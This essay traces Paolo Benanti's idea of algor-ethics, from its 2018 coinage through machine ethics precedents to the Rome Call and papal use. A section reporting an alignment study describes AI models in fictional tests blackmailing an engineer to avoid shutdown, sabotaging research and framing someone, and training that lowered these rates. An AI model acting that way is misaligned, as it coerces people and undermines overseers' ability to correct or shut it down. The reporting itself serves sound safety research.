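# Paolo Benanti's concept of algor-ethics

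## Who Paolo Benanti is and how he coined the word in 2018

Algor-ethics (in Italian *algoretica*) is an ethics of algorithms. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and moral theologian, coined the word in 2018 by combining "algorithm" and "ethics". At first he used it to mean moral values and norms translated into the language of machines, so that a computer could take account of them as it works. Many people now use the word more loosely. ThinkND's *Soc(AI)ety Seminars, Part 4*, part of an online series from the University of Notre Dame, defines it as the study of the ethical implications of technologies, AI in particular, and doesn't mention machines understanding values.

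Pope Francis took up "algorethics", the moral theologian Paolo Benanti's word, in 2019. In September 2023 Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, told the United Nations General Assembly that "algorethics" needed practical application. Both uses appear in a short history of the word on the website of the Rome Call for AI Ethics (2023). The Rome Call is a voluntary statement of principles launched in 2020 by the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's body on bioethics and related questions. The Vatican has remained interested in the subject under Pope Leo XIV. His first encyclical, a formal letter on the Church's teaching published in May 2026, uses the word "algorithm" 19 times, by the count of NPR (2026).

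### From engineering to moral theology

Benanti was born in Rome in 1973 to an engineer and a teacher, and first studied engineering. In 1999 he left university and entered the Third Order Regular of St Francis, an order of Franciscan friars. He began teaching at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome in 2008, became a priest in 2009 and finished a doctorate in moral theology at the Gregorian in 2012.

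Benanti's doctoral thesis, *The Cyborg*, dealt with the human body in what he called the posthuman era. He then wrote books on drugs that sharpen thinking, neurotechnology and synthetic meat. He taught bioethics and sexual morality, the usual subjects for a Catholic moral theologian, as well as neuroethics and the ethics of technology. He therefore came to AI fairly late, through medicine and the body, with little influence from computer science.

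Benanti's career sped up in 2018, when he published four books and Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, made him a corresponding member with a particular brief for artificial intelligence. He went on to advise Pope Francis on the subject and now advises Leo XIV. He has since left the Gregorian for Luiss, a private university in Rome, and also teaches the ethics of technology at Seattle University, according to Gaggi (2026) in *Non si vede ma è ovunque*, a review in the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. Gaggi counts Benanti among the sharpest and best-informed writers on AI, citing his engineering background and his public roles, which have put him face to face with the heads of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Palantir. The second reason seems stronger, because the engineering courses of the 1990s were very different from present-day machine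 learning.

### The techno-human condition

Behind the new word lies an older idea of Benanti's, which he calls the "techno-human condition". It gave him the title of one book in 2016 and the subtitle of another, *Homo Faber*, in 2018. (The phrase itself was already in circulation: Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz, two American scholars of technology and society, had published a book called *The Techno-Human Condition* in 2011.)

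The idea of the techno-human condition is that people have always dealt with the world through tools. Archaeologists name the earliest period of human history, the Palaeolithic or Old Stone Age, after its chipped stone tools, and Benanti takes this as a sign that nobody can tell the history of human beings without the history of what they made. On this view, the condition has always been the ordinary human situation, not something that began with the smartphone or that a future machine could bring about.

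Benanti contrasts this with the view of the twentieth-century German philosopher Arnold Gehlen, who held that humans are deficient animals that lack claws, fur and reliable instincts, and make tools to compensate. Benanti argues instead that humans have a *surplus*, something in them that goes beyond what their biology can hold, and that they express it through technology. Humans can gain new abilities from artefacts within a lifetime, while other species depend on their genes and change slowly.

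His example is a student who takes notes in a lecture because memory cannot hold everything. This does not obviously help him against Gehlen, since a memory that cannot hold a lecture looks a lot like a deficiency. The two descriptions probably fit the same facts and differ in attitude. Someone who sees tools as crutches will see a more powerful tool as a reminder of weakness and perhaps a rival. But if tools express what people are, technology is good in itself (Benanti calls it a gift), and the moral question is what people do with it. He says the first human to pick up a club in a cave already had to ask whether it was a tool or a weapon.

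Benanti also counts language as a technology, which matters for algor-ethics. He says it made all other technologies possible because it lets people tell each other about things that are absent, past or imagined. Law and any shared sense of duty are made of language. When the technology of language changes, he argues, people's picture of the world changes with it. He draws on the historian Alfred Crosby, who traced Europe's later dominance to a habit of measuring. In Benanti's account, Europeans came to treat space and time as quantities with printing. Maps turned space into distances, and mechanical clocks replaced hours whose length had varied with the seasons. This is a large causal claim, and Benanti himself describes the change as developing over centuries. Computing is then the next stage, in which machines process language.

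Benanti set out the argument at this length only some years after 2018, so he may not have had every step of it in mind when he coined the word. But it does explain why algor-ethics calls for a language, which would otherwise seem odd. Someone who thinks of computers as calculating machines and worries about what they do will tend to ask for rules or inspectors instead.

### Algorithms and algocracy

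An algorithm, such as long division, is a fixed series of steps that leads from a problem to an answer. The name goes back to al-Khwārizmī, a ninth-century Persian mathematician whose book on Hindu numerals circulated in Latin as *Algorithmi de Numero Indorum*. The modern sense, a procedure that solves a mathematical problem in a finite number of steps, dates only from the early twentieth century, according to the University of Melbourne's *Why are algorithms called algorithms?*.

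Some algorithms, such as long division, raise no moral questions, but others do. Suppose a bank writes a program that adds points for a mortgage applicant's income, subtracts points for missed payments, and rejects everyone who scores below 600. The steps are simple, but someone at the bank chose what to count, how much weight to give it and where to set the cut-off, and each choice affects who gets a mortgage. A machine-learning system works out the weights from past cases. This makes the human choices harder to see, but people still pick the cases and decide what counts as a good result.

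Benanti (2019) makes this point in an article for the Italian Catholic site *Settimana News*, published in May of that year. People sometimes present algorithmic systems as technical and free of values, he writes, and they are anything but. Building one takes judgement, and so building one is an ethical act. Benanti does not treat this as purely bad news. Programs that match kidney donors with patients may solve a real moral problem fairly and efficiently, while badly designed ones have amplified prejudices that were already there. For the second kind he points to a case that the American news organisation ProPublica had brought to light. All of this seems right, but it only gets part of the way to algor-ethics. That designers put values into programs, knowingly or not, does not show that anyone can write moral values down in a form a machine could use. (The word algor-ethics does not occur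 in the article, a year after he had coined it.)

Benanti proposes algor-ethics in opposition to "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. The sociologist A. Aneesh had already used that word in *Virtual Migration* (2006), a study of programmers who worked for American companies from India. Aneesh asked how such work was coordinated across continents. In a bureaucracy, people follow rules because they know them and may be punished for breaking them; in a market, they respond to prices. Software controlled the programmers in a third way, by determining what they could do. For example, if a form will not accept a blank field, employees do not need to know the rule about blank fields and no supervisor needs to enforce it.

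John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of law and technology, brought the word "algocracy" into political philosophy with "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). His concern was legitimacy. He argued that citizens have reason to accept a public decision partly because they can follow how officials reached it and take some part in the process. If officials rely on algorithms that people cannot follow, that reason weakens, even if the decisions get better. Danaher considered resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them, but doubted that either would work without giving up other things people value.

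Aneesh's algocracy is a way of organising work, and Danaher's is a gradual loss of participation in government. Benanti's use is broader and more dramatic than either. The organisers of the Rome Call for AI Ethics describe algor-ethics as opposed to "the domination of algorithms", and domination has remained his theme. In *La nuova logica del dominio* ("The New Logic of Domination"), the book that Gaggi reviewed in 2026, Benanti describes computational power as a disembodied force that sits in networks, where power once sat in palaces, and that shapes opinions, habits and even identity. Over the years, however, he has become more specific about who is responsible. Much of the new book concerns the four or five companies that dominate AI. In *L'eterna lotta tra etica e potere*, Maffettone, a political philosopher who has co-written newspaper editorials with Benanti and is a friendly reader,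 takes the book as the story of how a movement to democratise information ended in history's greatest concentration of power. If that is the problem, "rule by algorithms" may not be the right name for it, since the rulers would be the people who own the algorithms.

### The talk and the book

The organisers of the Rome Call for AI Ethics state on its website that Benanti coined the word in 2018 and first used it in *Oracoli. Tra algoretica e algocrazia* ("Oracles: Between Algor-ethics and Algocracy"), published by Luca Sossella that year. Benanti was scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, the Vatican foundation that promotes the Rome Call, so the organisers are well placed to know but not impartial. They may well be wrong that the word first appeared in that book.

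In May 2018 Benanti gave a talk at TEDxRoma, a locally organised TED event, under the title *Algor-Ethics: Developing a Language for a Human-Centered AI* (Benanti, 2018). His book *Oracoli* could have come first only if it was out by that spring, and lists of his works give its year but no month. Slight evidence for a later date is that its publisher, Luca Sossella, was still promoting a lecture series called *Oracoli* in Bologna in March and April 2019. The programme, Unipol's *Oracoli* (2019), has Benanti speaking on 2 April. That would suit a book from late 2018, but publishers promote older books too, and the series had three other speakers and its own subtitle. The talk's online title and description may also have been written after the event. Still, the talk is the earliest use with a known month, and nobody has supplied a publication date showing that the book came first.

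The order of the two appearances matters because the word has a different emphasis in each. The book's title makes a political contrast between algor-ethics and rule by algorithms. In the talk, algor-ethics is closer to a technical project. According to the talk's published description, innovation that harms nobody and does not create great imbalances across the world requires joining ethics to technology. Benanti would join them by making moral value "something understandable for a machine", and for that he wants a universal language with the human being at its centre.

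The description is only two sentences long, and it leaves open whose values the language would express, who would write it, and whether "universal" means that all cultures would share it or that all machines could read it. Its intended audience is also unclear. The language is for machines, but in the same sentence algor-ethics "constantly reminds us" that the machine serves people and not the reverse, which is a reminder for people. (The "us" is in the English version. The Italian doesn't specify who is reminded, so it could be the machine.) From the start, the word covered both a specification that a computer can process and a motto for the people who build computers, which are very different things to produce.

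Benanti repeated the sentence about a universal language and an algor-ethics almost word for word in a second article for *Settimana News*, published in August (Benanti, 2019). The Pope was using the term three months later.

### A new word for an older subject

Benanti probably coined the word, but others had already written about the subject. Two years before the talk, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) argued for an "algorithmic ethics" in *When the Algorithm Itself is a Racist*. They held that one can judge whether a particular published algorithm is improper in itself, and disagreed with analysts who thought algorithms too complex, too secret or too general to judge morally. They wanted a practical ethics for making such judgments that considered virtues and norms as well as consequences. In Spain, Monasterio Astobiza (2017) described algorithmic ethics as one of several branches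 of ethics that deal with digital technology. That paper discusses algorithms that discriminate by income, ethnicity or sex, and ends with recommendations for building ethical algorithms.

Both use two ordinary words, "algorithmic" and "ethics", where Benanti uses one new word. No known use of the fused word in English, French, Italian or Spanish predates 2018. This doesn't prove that Benanti was first, since the two halves fit together so easily that somebody may well have joined them earlier in a blog post or a conference title. Such a use would not change much, because the people who made the word known got it from Benanti.

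In 2018 Benanti added the name and the demand that machines should be able to understand the ethics, whereas Sandvig and colleagues wanted people to judge algorithms. The demand had a precedent in machine ethics, the research field that tries to make machines follow moral rules or reasons. Gaggi, writing eight years after the talk, doesn't mention the demand and says only that Benanti "rebaptised" the ethics of technology as *algoretica*.

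## The proposal: moral values in a form a machine can use

Benanti gave more detail about his moral language for machines in *Algor-ethics to ensure that machines remain at the service of man*, an interview with the Italian Catholic news agency SIR. The interview is undated, but it calls the group of AI experts at Italy's Ministry of Economic Development "recently created". The ministry picked Benanti for that group at the end of 2018, according to *L'intelligenza artificiale cambia il modo con cui facciamo tutte le cose* (2020), an interview published by Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento. He therefore probably spoke to SIR in early 2019.

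### The argument of the interview

Benanti begins by distinguishing progress from development. Innovation counts as development only if it serves the common good as Catholic social teaching understands it, so something has to tie innovation to ethical values. He says this is hard with AI because the values behind a machine's decisions are numerical. (He uses "value" in two senses. In the mortgage program described earlier, the cut-off of 600 is a numerical value and fairness to applicants is an ethical one.) Someone therefore has to translate ethical values into a form that machines can use. Ethics consists of principles, evaluations and norms, and algor-ethics would likewise contain "tables of values, principles and norms translated into the language of machines".

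People could apply ethics themselves when they build, inspect and buy machines, so ethics doesn't have to go inside machines just because they work with numbers. Benanti wants people to do this too: he asks for independent bodies to certify AI systems, and wonders whether the "black boxes" of proprietary software should become transparent "crystal" ones. But he gives no sample table, and when SIR asks how the translation would work, he turns to a different idea.

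This idea is to "insinuate" a kind of uncertainty into the machine. When in doubt, it would ask "the bearer of that ethical code", meaning a human being, to validate its decision. It would look for the best solution together with people instead of only answering yes or no. Benanti offers this only as a possible model and doesn't say how it relates to the tables. He probably means that the tables will always have gaps and that people will fill them.

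What the machine is uncertain about also matters. *Cronache romane* (Tesio, Di Corinto and Pizzetti, 2019), an exchange on the mailing list of the Nexa Center in Turin, discusses a text by an unnamed cleric. The cleric is almost certainly Benanti, since the text contains both the term "algor-ethics" and the machine that asks when unsure. He adds that Google and Uber were attempting something similar with special statistical libraries. These were probably TensorFlow Probability and Pyro, two sets of programming tools that let software work with a spread of probabilities instead of a single answer. A car can use such tools to estimate the chance that a shape in the road is a pedestrian, but they do not determine whether it would be right to swerve into a cyclist to avoid one. Benanti needs machines that can recognise moral doubt as well as factual doubt, and the libraries help with moral doubt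 only once somebody has expressed the moral question as a quantity.

### Four things a machine should learn

Benanti listed what machines need before he coined the word "algor-ethics". The list appeared in October 2017 in "Il lavoro nell'epoca della Machina sapiens" ("Work in the Age of Machina Sapiens"), an article on work and robots in the journal *Oikonomia*. His basic rule for robots that work beside people is the medical maxim *primum non nocere*, first do no harm. He thought this was not enough and named four more things for robots to learn.

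One trait is intuition. Someone who sees a colleague with an armful of parcels knows to help, and a robot should likewise work out what the people around it are trying to do. Another is intelligibility. A robot arm reaching for a jar follows the path that takes the least time and energy, while a person reaches in a way that lets others see which jar they are after. Benanti wants robots to move so that people can read them, even if this is less efficient. A third is adaptability. A self-driving car, for instance, should suit its passengers, since a driving style that exasperates one may terrify another. The last trait is "adequacy of goals". If the people in a room have something more important to do, a robot vacuum cleaner should clean a little and come back later, rather than always collect as much dust as it can. Benanti calls this "artificial humility".

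Much of this is closer to good manners than to what most people mean by ethics, which makes it easier to test. An engineer could ask bystanders which jar the arm is heading for and count the right answers. Benanti wanted independent algorithms to measure all four traits and outside bodies to certify them, modelled on the CE mark for machinery sold in Europe. A test for humility is harder to imagine. Still, the vacuum cleaner clearly foreshadows the machine that asks, because its goal is provisional and the people in the room can change it.

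### How unsure is unsure enough?

Benanti doesn't say how much doubt should make a machine stop and ask, so somebody would have to decide. Suppose, in an example that isn't his, that a bank lets a program decide mortgage applications and scores the results. A correct automatic decision earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 40, and asking an employee loses 1.

Let *p* be the probability that the program is right. If it decides alone, its expected score is 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*), which comes to 50*p* − 40. If the employee is always right, asking gives 10 − 1 = 9. Deciding alone is better only when 50*p* − 40 is more than 9, so the program should decide alone only when it is more than 98% confident.

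Now suppose the employee gets 5% of cases wrong. Asking is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 − 1 = 6.5, and the threshold falls to 93%, so the program should consult people less when their judgement is worse.

All of this is arithmetic, and engineers have long known the principle. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to guess. The moral judgement lies in choosing the 40. If the bank thinks a wrong decision causes no further loss beyond the 10, it will choose 0, and with a perfect employee the threshold drops to 90%. If it chooses 90, the threshold rises to 99%. When the program is 95% sure about an applicant, a person makes the decision at 40 and the program makes it at 0. The bank also has to decide whether to count its own loss or that of the family that didn't get the house. And a single figure covers two different mistakes, refusing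 someone who would have repaid and lending to someone who can't.

The arithmetic also relies on the program's confidence being accurate. A program that reports 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time will never refer a case to a person. Tesio, a programmer, made a related complaint that if the statistical libraries gained some technical or legal standing, they would mostly relieve companies of responsibility for their products' mistakes. The bank in the example could defend a bad refusal by saying that the program had been 98.5% sure. Benanti would presumably answer with certification, but a certifier would also need a view about the 40.

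### Machine ethics and Stuart Russell

The main parts of the proposal had precedents. *Oltre l'algoritmo* (Pianca, 2022) gives a critical account of machine ethics, a field that emerged at the start of this century. Two of its leading figures, Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, wanted to shift part of the burden of behaving ethically from designers and users to the computer systems themselves, because computers increasingly act too fast for people to check each step. That speed is awkward for Benanti, because it also leaves a machine no time to stop and ask a person.

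Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a machine that could justify its actions by appeal to an ethical principle. They had also built something very like a table of values. In work described in 2007, they took cases in which a patient refuses treatment and scored each possible response from −2 to +2 on the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. A learning program used ethicists' verdicts on a few cases to derive a rule for when a doctor should challenge the refusal. A later system of theirs reminded patients to take their medicine and determined when to notify a supervisor, so it also handed some decisions to people.

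The machine's doubt has a closer precedent in the work of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell argues that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining unsure what they are, and learn them from what people do. In 2016, he and colleagues modelled mathematically a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the robot is unsure whether the plan is good for the person, and the person judges well, it does best to wait, because the person would stop it only for a good reason. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes surer of the plan or the person's judgement gets worse, much as the bank's threshold fell with a fallible employee. Russell's robot has to infer what people want without a table to consult. Benanti wants both a written code and doubt, but gives no mechanism for either.

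Benanti names none of these people in the SIR interview. In the 2017 article he cites Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines*, but not the Andersons or Russell. He also says that the philosopher Philippa Foot asked in 1967 how a robotic vehicle should choose between killing five people and killing one, but Foot's tram had a human driver, and her essay was about abortion. Russell presented the idea in a TED talk in 2017, a year before Benanti's TEDxRoma talk, though there is no evidence that Benanti took it from there.

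The proposal contains little new engineering. Benanti's own contribution was to give a moral basis for the machine's deference to people and to propose an institution to enforce it. People set the priorities because they have dignity and the algorithm does not, and independent certifiers check that the machine defers to them. Wallach, as Pianca reports, thought that freedom from emotion might make computers perfect moral reasoners, whereas Benanti wants them to return some moral questions to people.

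### Measuring values and agreeing on them

A table that a computer can calculate with seems to require that somebody can measure values, and perhaps nobody can. It is unclear how much privacy is worth a given amount of safety, or whether the question has an answer. *Sulla moralità artificiale* (Tafani, 2020) opens with Susan Leigh Anderson's remark that machine ethics depends on a conviction, "or hope", that ethics can be made computable. Tafani pairs this remark with the "law of the instrument", according to which a child with a hammer finds that everything needs hammering. Pianca notes that several writers think only utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, can be computed. If they are right, choosing to compute ethics means choosing a moral theory before anyone has filled in the table.

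Benanti can reply that his tables also hold norms, which don't require a numerical rate for trading one value against another. A bank can forbid its program to use an applicant's religion, for example. This works well for prohibitions on what a program does, but less well for harms it might cause, since nearly everything carries some risk. A car programmed never to endanger a life could not drive at all. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which again requires a number.

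A better reply relies on the machine's doubt. The program could treat privacy and safety as separate values and call a person when they conflict, since people can decide between values without assigning numbers to them. This is probably Benanti's best answer, but calling a person takes time, and he himself wrote in 2017 that thinking machines are of great interest where the time to decide is short.

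Pianca also objects, more radically, that machines can't make moral decisions at all because they lack lived bodies, consciousness and intentions. This is an argument against trying to build a moral agent, which Benanti doesn't hope to do. He told SIR that machines would never become conscious. He also compared people's relationship with AI to that of rescuers with their dogs, and a handler can teach a dog restraint without considering it a moral agent.

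Disagreement about values is the harder problem, and Benanti acknowledges it. He told Fondazione Bruno Kessler that two doctors may recommend different treatments without either being wrong. He also discussed a self-driving car that has to sacrifice someone at a junction. He said Germany had given the passenger's life the same weight as the pedestrian's, the United States had not settled the matter, and "we" (presumably Italy) had yet to answer. Asked whether the whole world could share an ethics, he suggested that an ethics of virtues finds much wider acceptance than one of rules. That may be so, but people can agree on a virtue such as fairness partly because it leaves open the details that a bank's program has to specify.

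If the machine asks, each person could answer according to their own values, and nobody would need a universal table. This works well for the vacuum cleaner but not for the mortgage, because the applicant and the employee may disagree and the program asks only the employee. The call for a shared ethical system especially alarmed Tesio, who feared that a house full of machines applying one ethic would gradually train people to accept it. The best reply is that a society can settle such questions politically, as Benanti says Germany did. He told Fondazione Bruno Kessler that ethical questions belong to a social pact, and that a democracy needs someone to watch over it. But then politics determines the contents of the table, and algor-ethics is only a way of carrying them out.

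### From tables to training

Benanti described AI to SIR as designed only for specific tasks. A table of values is easier to imagine for such a system. A bank, for example, can list the kinds of decision that a mortgage program will face. The leading models of 2026 are general. One model may advise on a divorce, write software and operate other programs on its own, so nobody can list its decisions in advance. Such models also learn norms largely through training on huge numbers of examples. Benanti knew that modern AI worked this way, as the text discussed on the Nexa list describes it as trained and not programmed, but he never explained how a trained system would use a table.

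Researchers can now test whether written values shape how such a model behaves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did so in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic has written a "constitution", a document in ordinary prose about how Claude should act and why. The researchers put models in fictional situations where wrongdoing would help the models reach a goal. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down; in others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

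Models that chose blackmail often noticed the moral problem. One model called blackmail an ethical grey area, noted that the stakes were high and went ahead anyway. This is evidence against the idea that doubt will lead a machine to ask a human.

Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three situations. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, which only lowered the rate to 15%. They then generated new examples using an added instruction, which they removed before training. The most effective version of the instruction was to admit uncertainty about the right course, work openly within the rules, oppose deception and leave the final decision to humans. The resulting examples contained more moral reasoning, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. Two parts of that instruction are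 very close to what Benanti had proposed, although the result doesn't show which part of it lowered the rate.

In another set of examples, which had little in common with the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, then rewrote its answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Training on these conversations reduced misbehaviour to about zero and used roughly a tenth as much text as the first attempt. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. This is good evidence that the written values mattered, though rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too. Training on the advice also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit of its behaviour, while training on examples that closely resembled the tests did not.

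In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of such training lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning. A model that blackmails people in 19% of runs is still not safe, but the reduction is large for a method that consists only of training on documents.

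These results suggest that Benanti was right to think people could put values into a form that a machine can use, but probably wrong about the form, since the constitution is not a table and has not been translated into anything. Kutasov and colleagues' impression is that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than only showing it examples, and that doing both works best. They don't fully understand why training on documents is so effective, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test. The trained models also gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude believed or what "you" believe, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had not fully adopted Claude's character.

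## How the Rome Call and Pope Francis changed the meaning, 2019–2024

Pope Francis took up Benanti's word on 14 November 2019, at a Vatican conference on protecting children online. He called using ever better algorithms to find and remove illegal images an important field of research, and urged computer engineers to feel personally responsible for building the future. He gave them the task of promoting a new field of ethics, "algor-etica" in the Italian original, which the Holy See Press Office published as *Udienza ai partecipanti al Convegno "Promoting Digital Child Dignity"* (2019).

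The Vatican's English translation leaves the word out and says that engineers are to "help create a new ethics for our time". The translator may have avoided the word because few English readers knew it, but a new ethics is much broader than a new field of ethics. Doctors who study medical ethics, for example, don't expect to find a different morality there. Benanti later said in a Notre Dame seminar, which ThinkND put online, that algor-ethics is a new chapter in the book of ethics, not a new ethics.

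In the 2019 speech, algor-ethics is work for engineers, and the closest example is an image filter. The filter fits Benanti's original proposal rather well because it applies a prohibition that almost everybody accepts, so nobody has to settle whose values count. Someone still has to decide how many innocent family photographs it may flag. But Francis asked for conscientious engineers rather than for values in the language of machines.

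### A discipline in English, a frontier in Italian

Three months later, Francis was less willing to leave the matter to engineers. On 28 February 2020, Archbishop Paglia read out the Pope's address to the Pontifical Academy for Life, *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (Francis, 2020). In it, Francis argued that trusting the moral sense of researchers and developers was not enough. He wanted new social bodies to express the ethical views of users and educators.

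The meaning of algor-ethics moved in the same direction, and its aim became "a competent and shared review" of the processes that shape relations between people and technology. Such a review is closer to auditing, and to the work of the independent certifiers Benanti wanted, than to a language for machines. ThinkND's description of algor-ethics repeats this aim almost word for word, so the current, looser meaning probably comes largely from this address.

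In the English text, Francis calls algor-ethics "a new discipline". The Italian text, *Incontro con i partecipanti alla plenaria della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Francis, 2020), uses *una nuova frontiera* ("a new frontier"), which is vaguer and doesn't imply an academic field.

Francis also gave the word a specifically Catholic purpose. He named four principles of the Church's social teaching (the dignity of the person, justice, subsidiarity and solidarity) and called algor-ethics a bridge by which they could enter digital technologies. The Italian uses a stronger verb, meaning that the principles inscribe themselves in the technologies. This is about as close as Francis came to Benanti's translation of values, yet he expected it to happen through "cross-disciplinary dialogue" between people.

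He gave no example of how any of the four would work in software. Subsidiarity holds that a larger body should leave to a smaller one whatever the smaller one can do well. A bank might apply it by having its central program leave borderline mortgage applications to the local branch, which would be a version of Benanti's machine that refers uncertain cases to a person.

### Who signed the Rome Call, and what they signed

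The Academy launched the Rome Call on the same day. The Washington Post (2024) traces the Vatican's relationship with the technology companies to a speech on AI ethics that Benanti gave in 2018. The newspaper doesn't identify the speech, but it may have been the TEDxRoma talk. A senior Microsoft representative in Italy was in the audience and began meeting regularly with Benanti. They brought in Paglia, who wanted the Academy to look beyond its core subjects, such as stem cells. In February 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, visited Francis to discuss AI. Benanti helped bring the parties together and has promoted the Call since. The Call has no named author, so it is unclear how much of the wording is his.

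The first signatories were the Academy itself, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Italy's Ministry of Innovation, according to the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*. Their commitments are voluntary, as OPB's *Why G7 leaders are turning to a special guest* (2024) notes. Cisco had joined by June 2024, when the US Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB) listed it beside Microsoft and IBM in its report *AI*. The principles came with no test for companies that wanted to sign, and Paglia told The Washington Post that the Academy refused Huawei's request because it didn't really know what the people in charge there thought.

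The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a few pages long, with sections on ethics, education and rights. The term "algor-ethics" appears near the end, with two meanings in one paragraph. The sponsors first want an "algor-ethical" vision from the start of each algorithm's development, which they explain as "an approach of ethics by design". They then promise to work together for algor-ethics, defined as "the ethical use of AI" in line with a list of principles. Design and use are different activities, often carried out by different people, as when a bank uses a mortgage program it bought from another company.

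Six principles follow:

- **Transparency:** AI systems must "in principle" be explainable.
- **Inclusion:** developers must consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit and has the best possible conditions to develop.
- **Responsibility:** those who design and deploy AI must proceed responsibly and transparently.
- **Impartiality:** nobody should create bias or act on it, so as to safeguard fairness and human dignity.
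- **Reliability:** AI systems must be able to work reliably. (The Call adds nothing to this.)
- **Security and privacy:** systems must work securely and respect the privacy of users.

The wording of *The Call*, on the Rome Call for AI Ethics website, is stricter in places. Systems must be understandable "to all", and someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. The second change matters because a designer can proceed responsibly and still leave nobody to answer for the result.

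Traces of Benanti's first idea remain in the 2020 text. The sponsors write of values that people can "instil" in AI and principles that people should build into it. They are also looking for a common language, but for governments, companies and universities to share, whereas Benanti had wanted a universal language for machines.

### The Call beside other lists of principles

Lists of AI-ethics principles were already common by February 2020. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, had published five principles in May 2019 with the backing of 42 governments. That year, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls reduced 47 principles from six earlier documents to five. Four came from medical ethics: doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (non-maleficence), autonomy and justice. The fifth, "explicability", covered both how a system works and who is accountable for it. Anna Jobin,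 Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena also surveyed 84 sets of guidelines in 2019. No principle appeared in all of them, but transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in most.

The table sets the Call's principles beside the closest matches in the other lists. The matches are rough. For example, Jobin and colleagues counted inclusion together with fairness, and security under avoiding harm.

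| Rome Call | OECD | Floridi and Cowls | Documents, out of 84, in Jobin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Explicability | 73 |
| Inclusion | Inclusive growth | Justice | 68 |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Explicability | 60 |
| Impartiality | Fairness | Justice | 68 |
| Reliability | Robustness and safety | Non-maleficence | 60 |
| Security and privacy | Security; privacy | Non-maleficence | 60 for security, 47 for privacy |

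Nothing in the first column is new. By IBM's own account, its Principles for Trust and Transparency also proposed the six principles, so the company was signing up to what it already professed.

The less common ideas appear elsewhere in the Call and in the address that Paglia read. Jobin and colleagues found dignity in only 13 of the 84 documents, sustainability in 14 and solidarity in 6. Francis named dignity and solidarity among the principles that algor-ethics should carry into technology. The Call's sponsors write at length about care for the planet and want elderly people to have offline services while everything else goes digital. But their definition of algor-ethics mentions dignity only as a reason for impartiality, and it leaves out solidarity and the planet.

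The Rome Call also leaves out Benanti's idea of a machine that asks, since none of its six principles requires a machine to hand a decision to a person. The OECD's list comes closer, because it mentions a "capacity for human determination" among its safeguards. Floridi and Cowls come closer still, because their principle of autonomy says people should keep the power to decide which decisions to delegate.

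The main addition that "algor-ethics" makes to lists of AI principles is Benanti's demand that machines be able to use the ethics. The Rome Call keeps the term but turns this demand into a general aim of building principles into AI systems.

### Whether a machine could execute any of it

Most of the Call is addressed to people, and a computer could not act on an instruction to "proceed with responsibility". Two passages outside the six principles are easier to turn into instructions for a machine. The first says that people must know when they are interacting with a machine, and a chatbot can meet this requirement by opening every conversation with a notice. The second sets out a "duty of explanation", under which devices must be able to show people the logic behind a decision.

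The simple mortgage program described earlier could do that by printing, for example, that an applicant gained 700 points for income, lost 130 for missed payments and so fell 30 short of the 600 needed. This would be much harder for a machine-learning system with millions of weights. The sponsors also want a system's purpose to be understandable, but the mortgage program could only print a purpose that the bank had supplied.

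Someone has to define impartiality before a computer can check for it. Suppose 100 people from each of two districts apply for mortgages, and 80 from the first and 50 from the second would repay. A program that predicts repayment perfectly and lends to everyone who would repay approves 80 and 50, but someone may object that people from the second district have a worse chance of getting a loan. If the bank instead approves 65 from each, it has to refuse 15 people in the first district who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the second who would not. The people it refuses may also object, with some reason. Either rule is easy to program, but the principle that forbids bias doesn't determine which one to use.

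When signatories credit the Call with an effect, they describe its principles influencing managers' decisions. Smith told The Washington Post that Microsoft had built a tool that could copy a voice from a few seconds of speech, and had chosen not to release it. He said the Rome principles were part of what had helped the company take a broad-minded approach. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the emphasis on inclusion had influenced the company's decision to set up a fellowship, largely for researchers and civil society leaders from the Global South. Both accounts come from Microsoft, which might have withheld the tool anyway.

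### Benanti turns to power and purpose

Benanti's own use of the word was also changing. In an August blog post, Benanti (2020) wrote that thinking about algor-ethics meant thinking about how innovation could become development. He repeated this in *Colonialismo digitale* (2021), an article in the Vatican's newspaper, *L'Osservatore Romano*. The article discusses Shakir Mohamed, a South African researcher at the AI company DeepMind, who had called for the decolonisation of AI. With William Isaac and Marie-Therese Png, Mohamed argued that problems such as discriminatory algorithms have roots in colonialism. Benanti agreed that these problems, and the "ghost work" of the hidden labourers behind AI systems, did not look like accidents.

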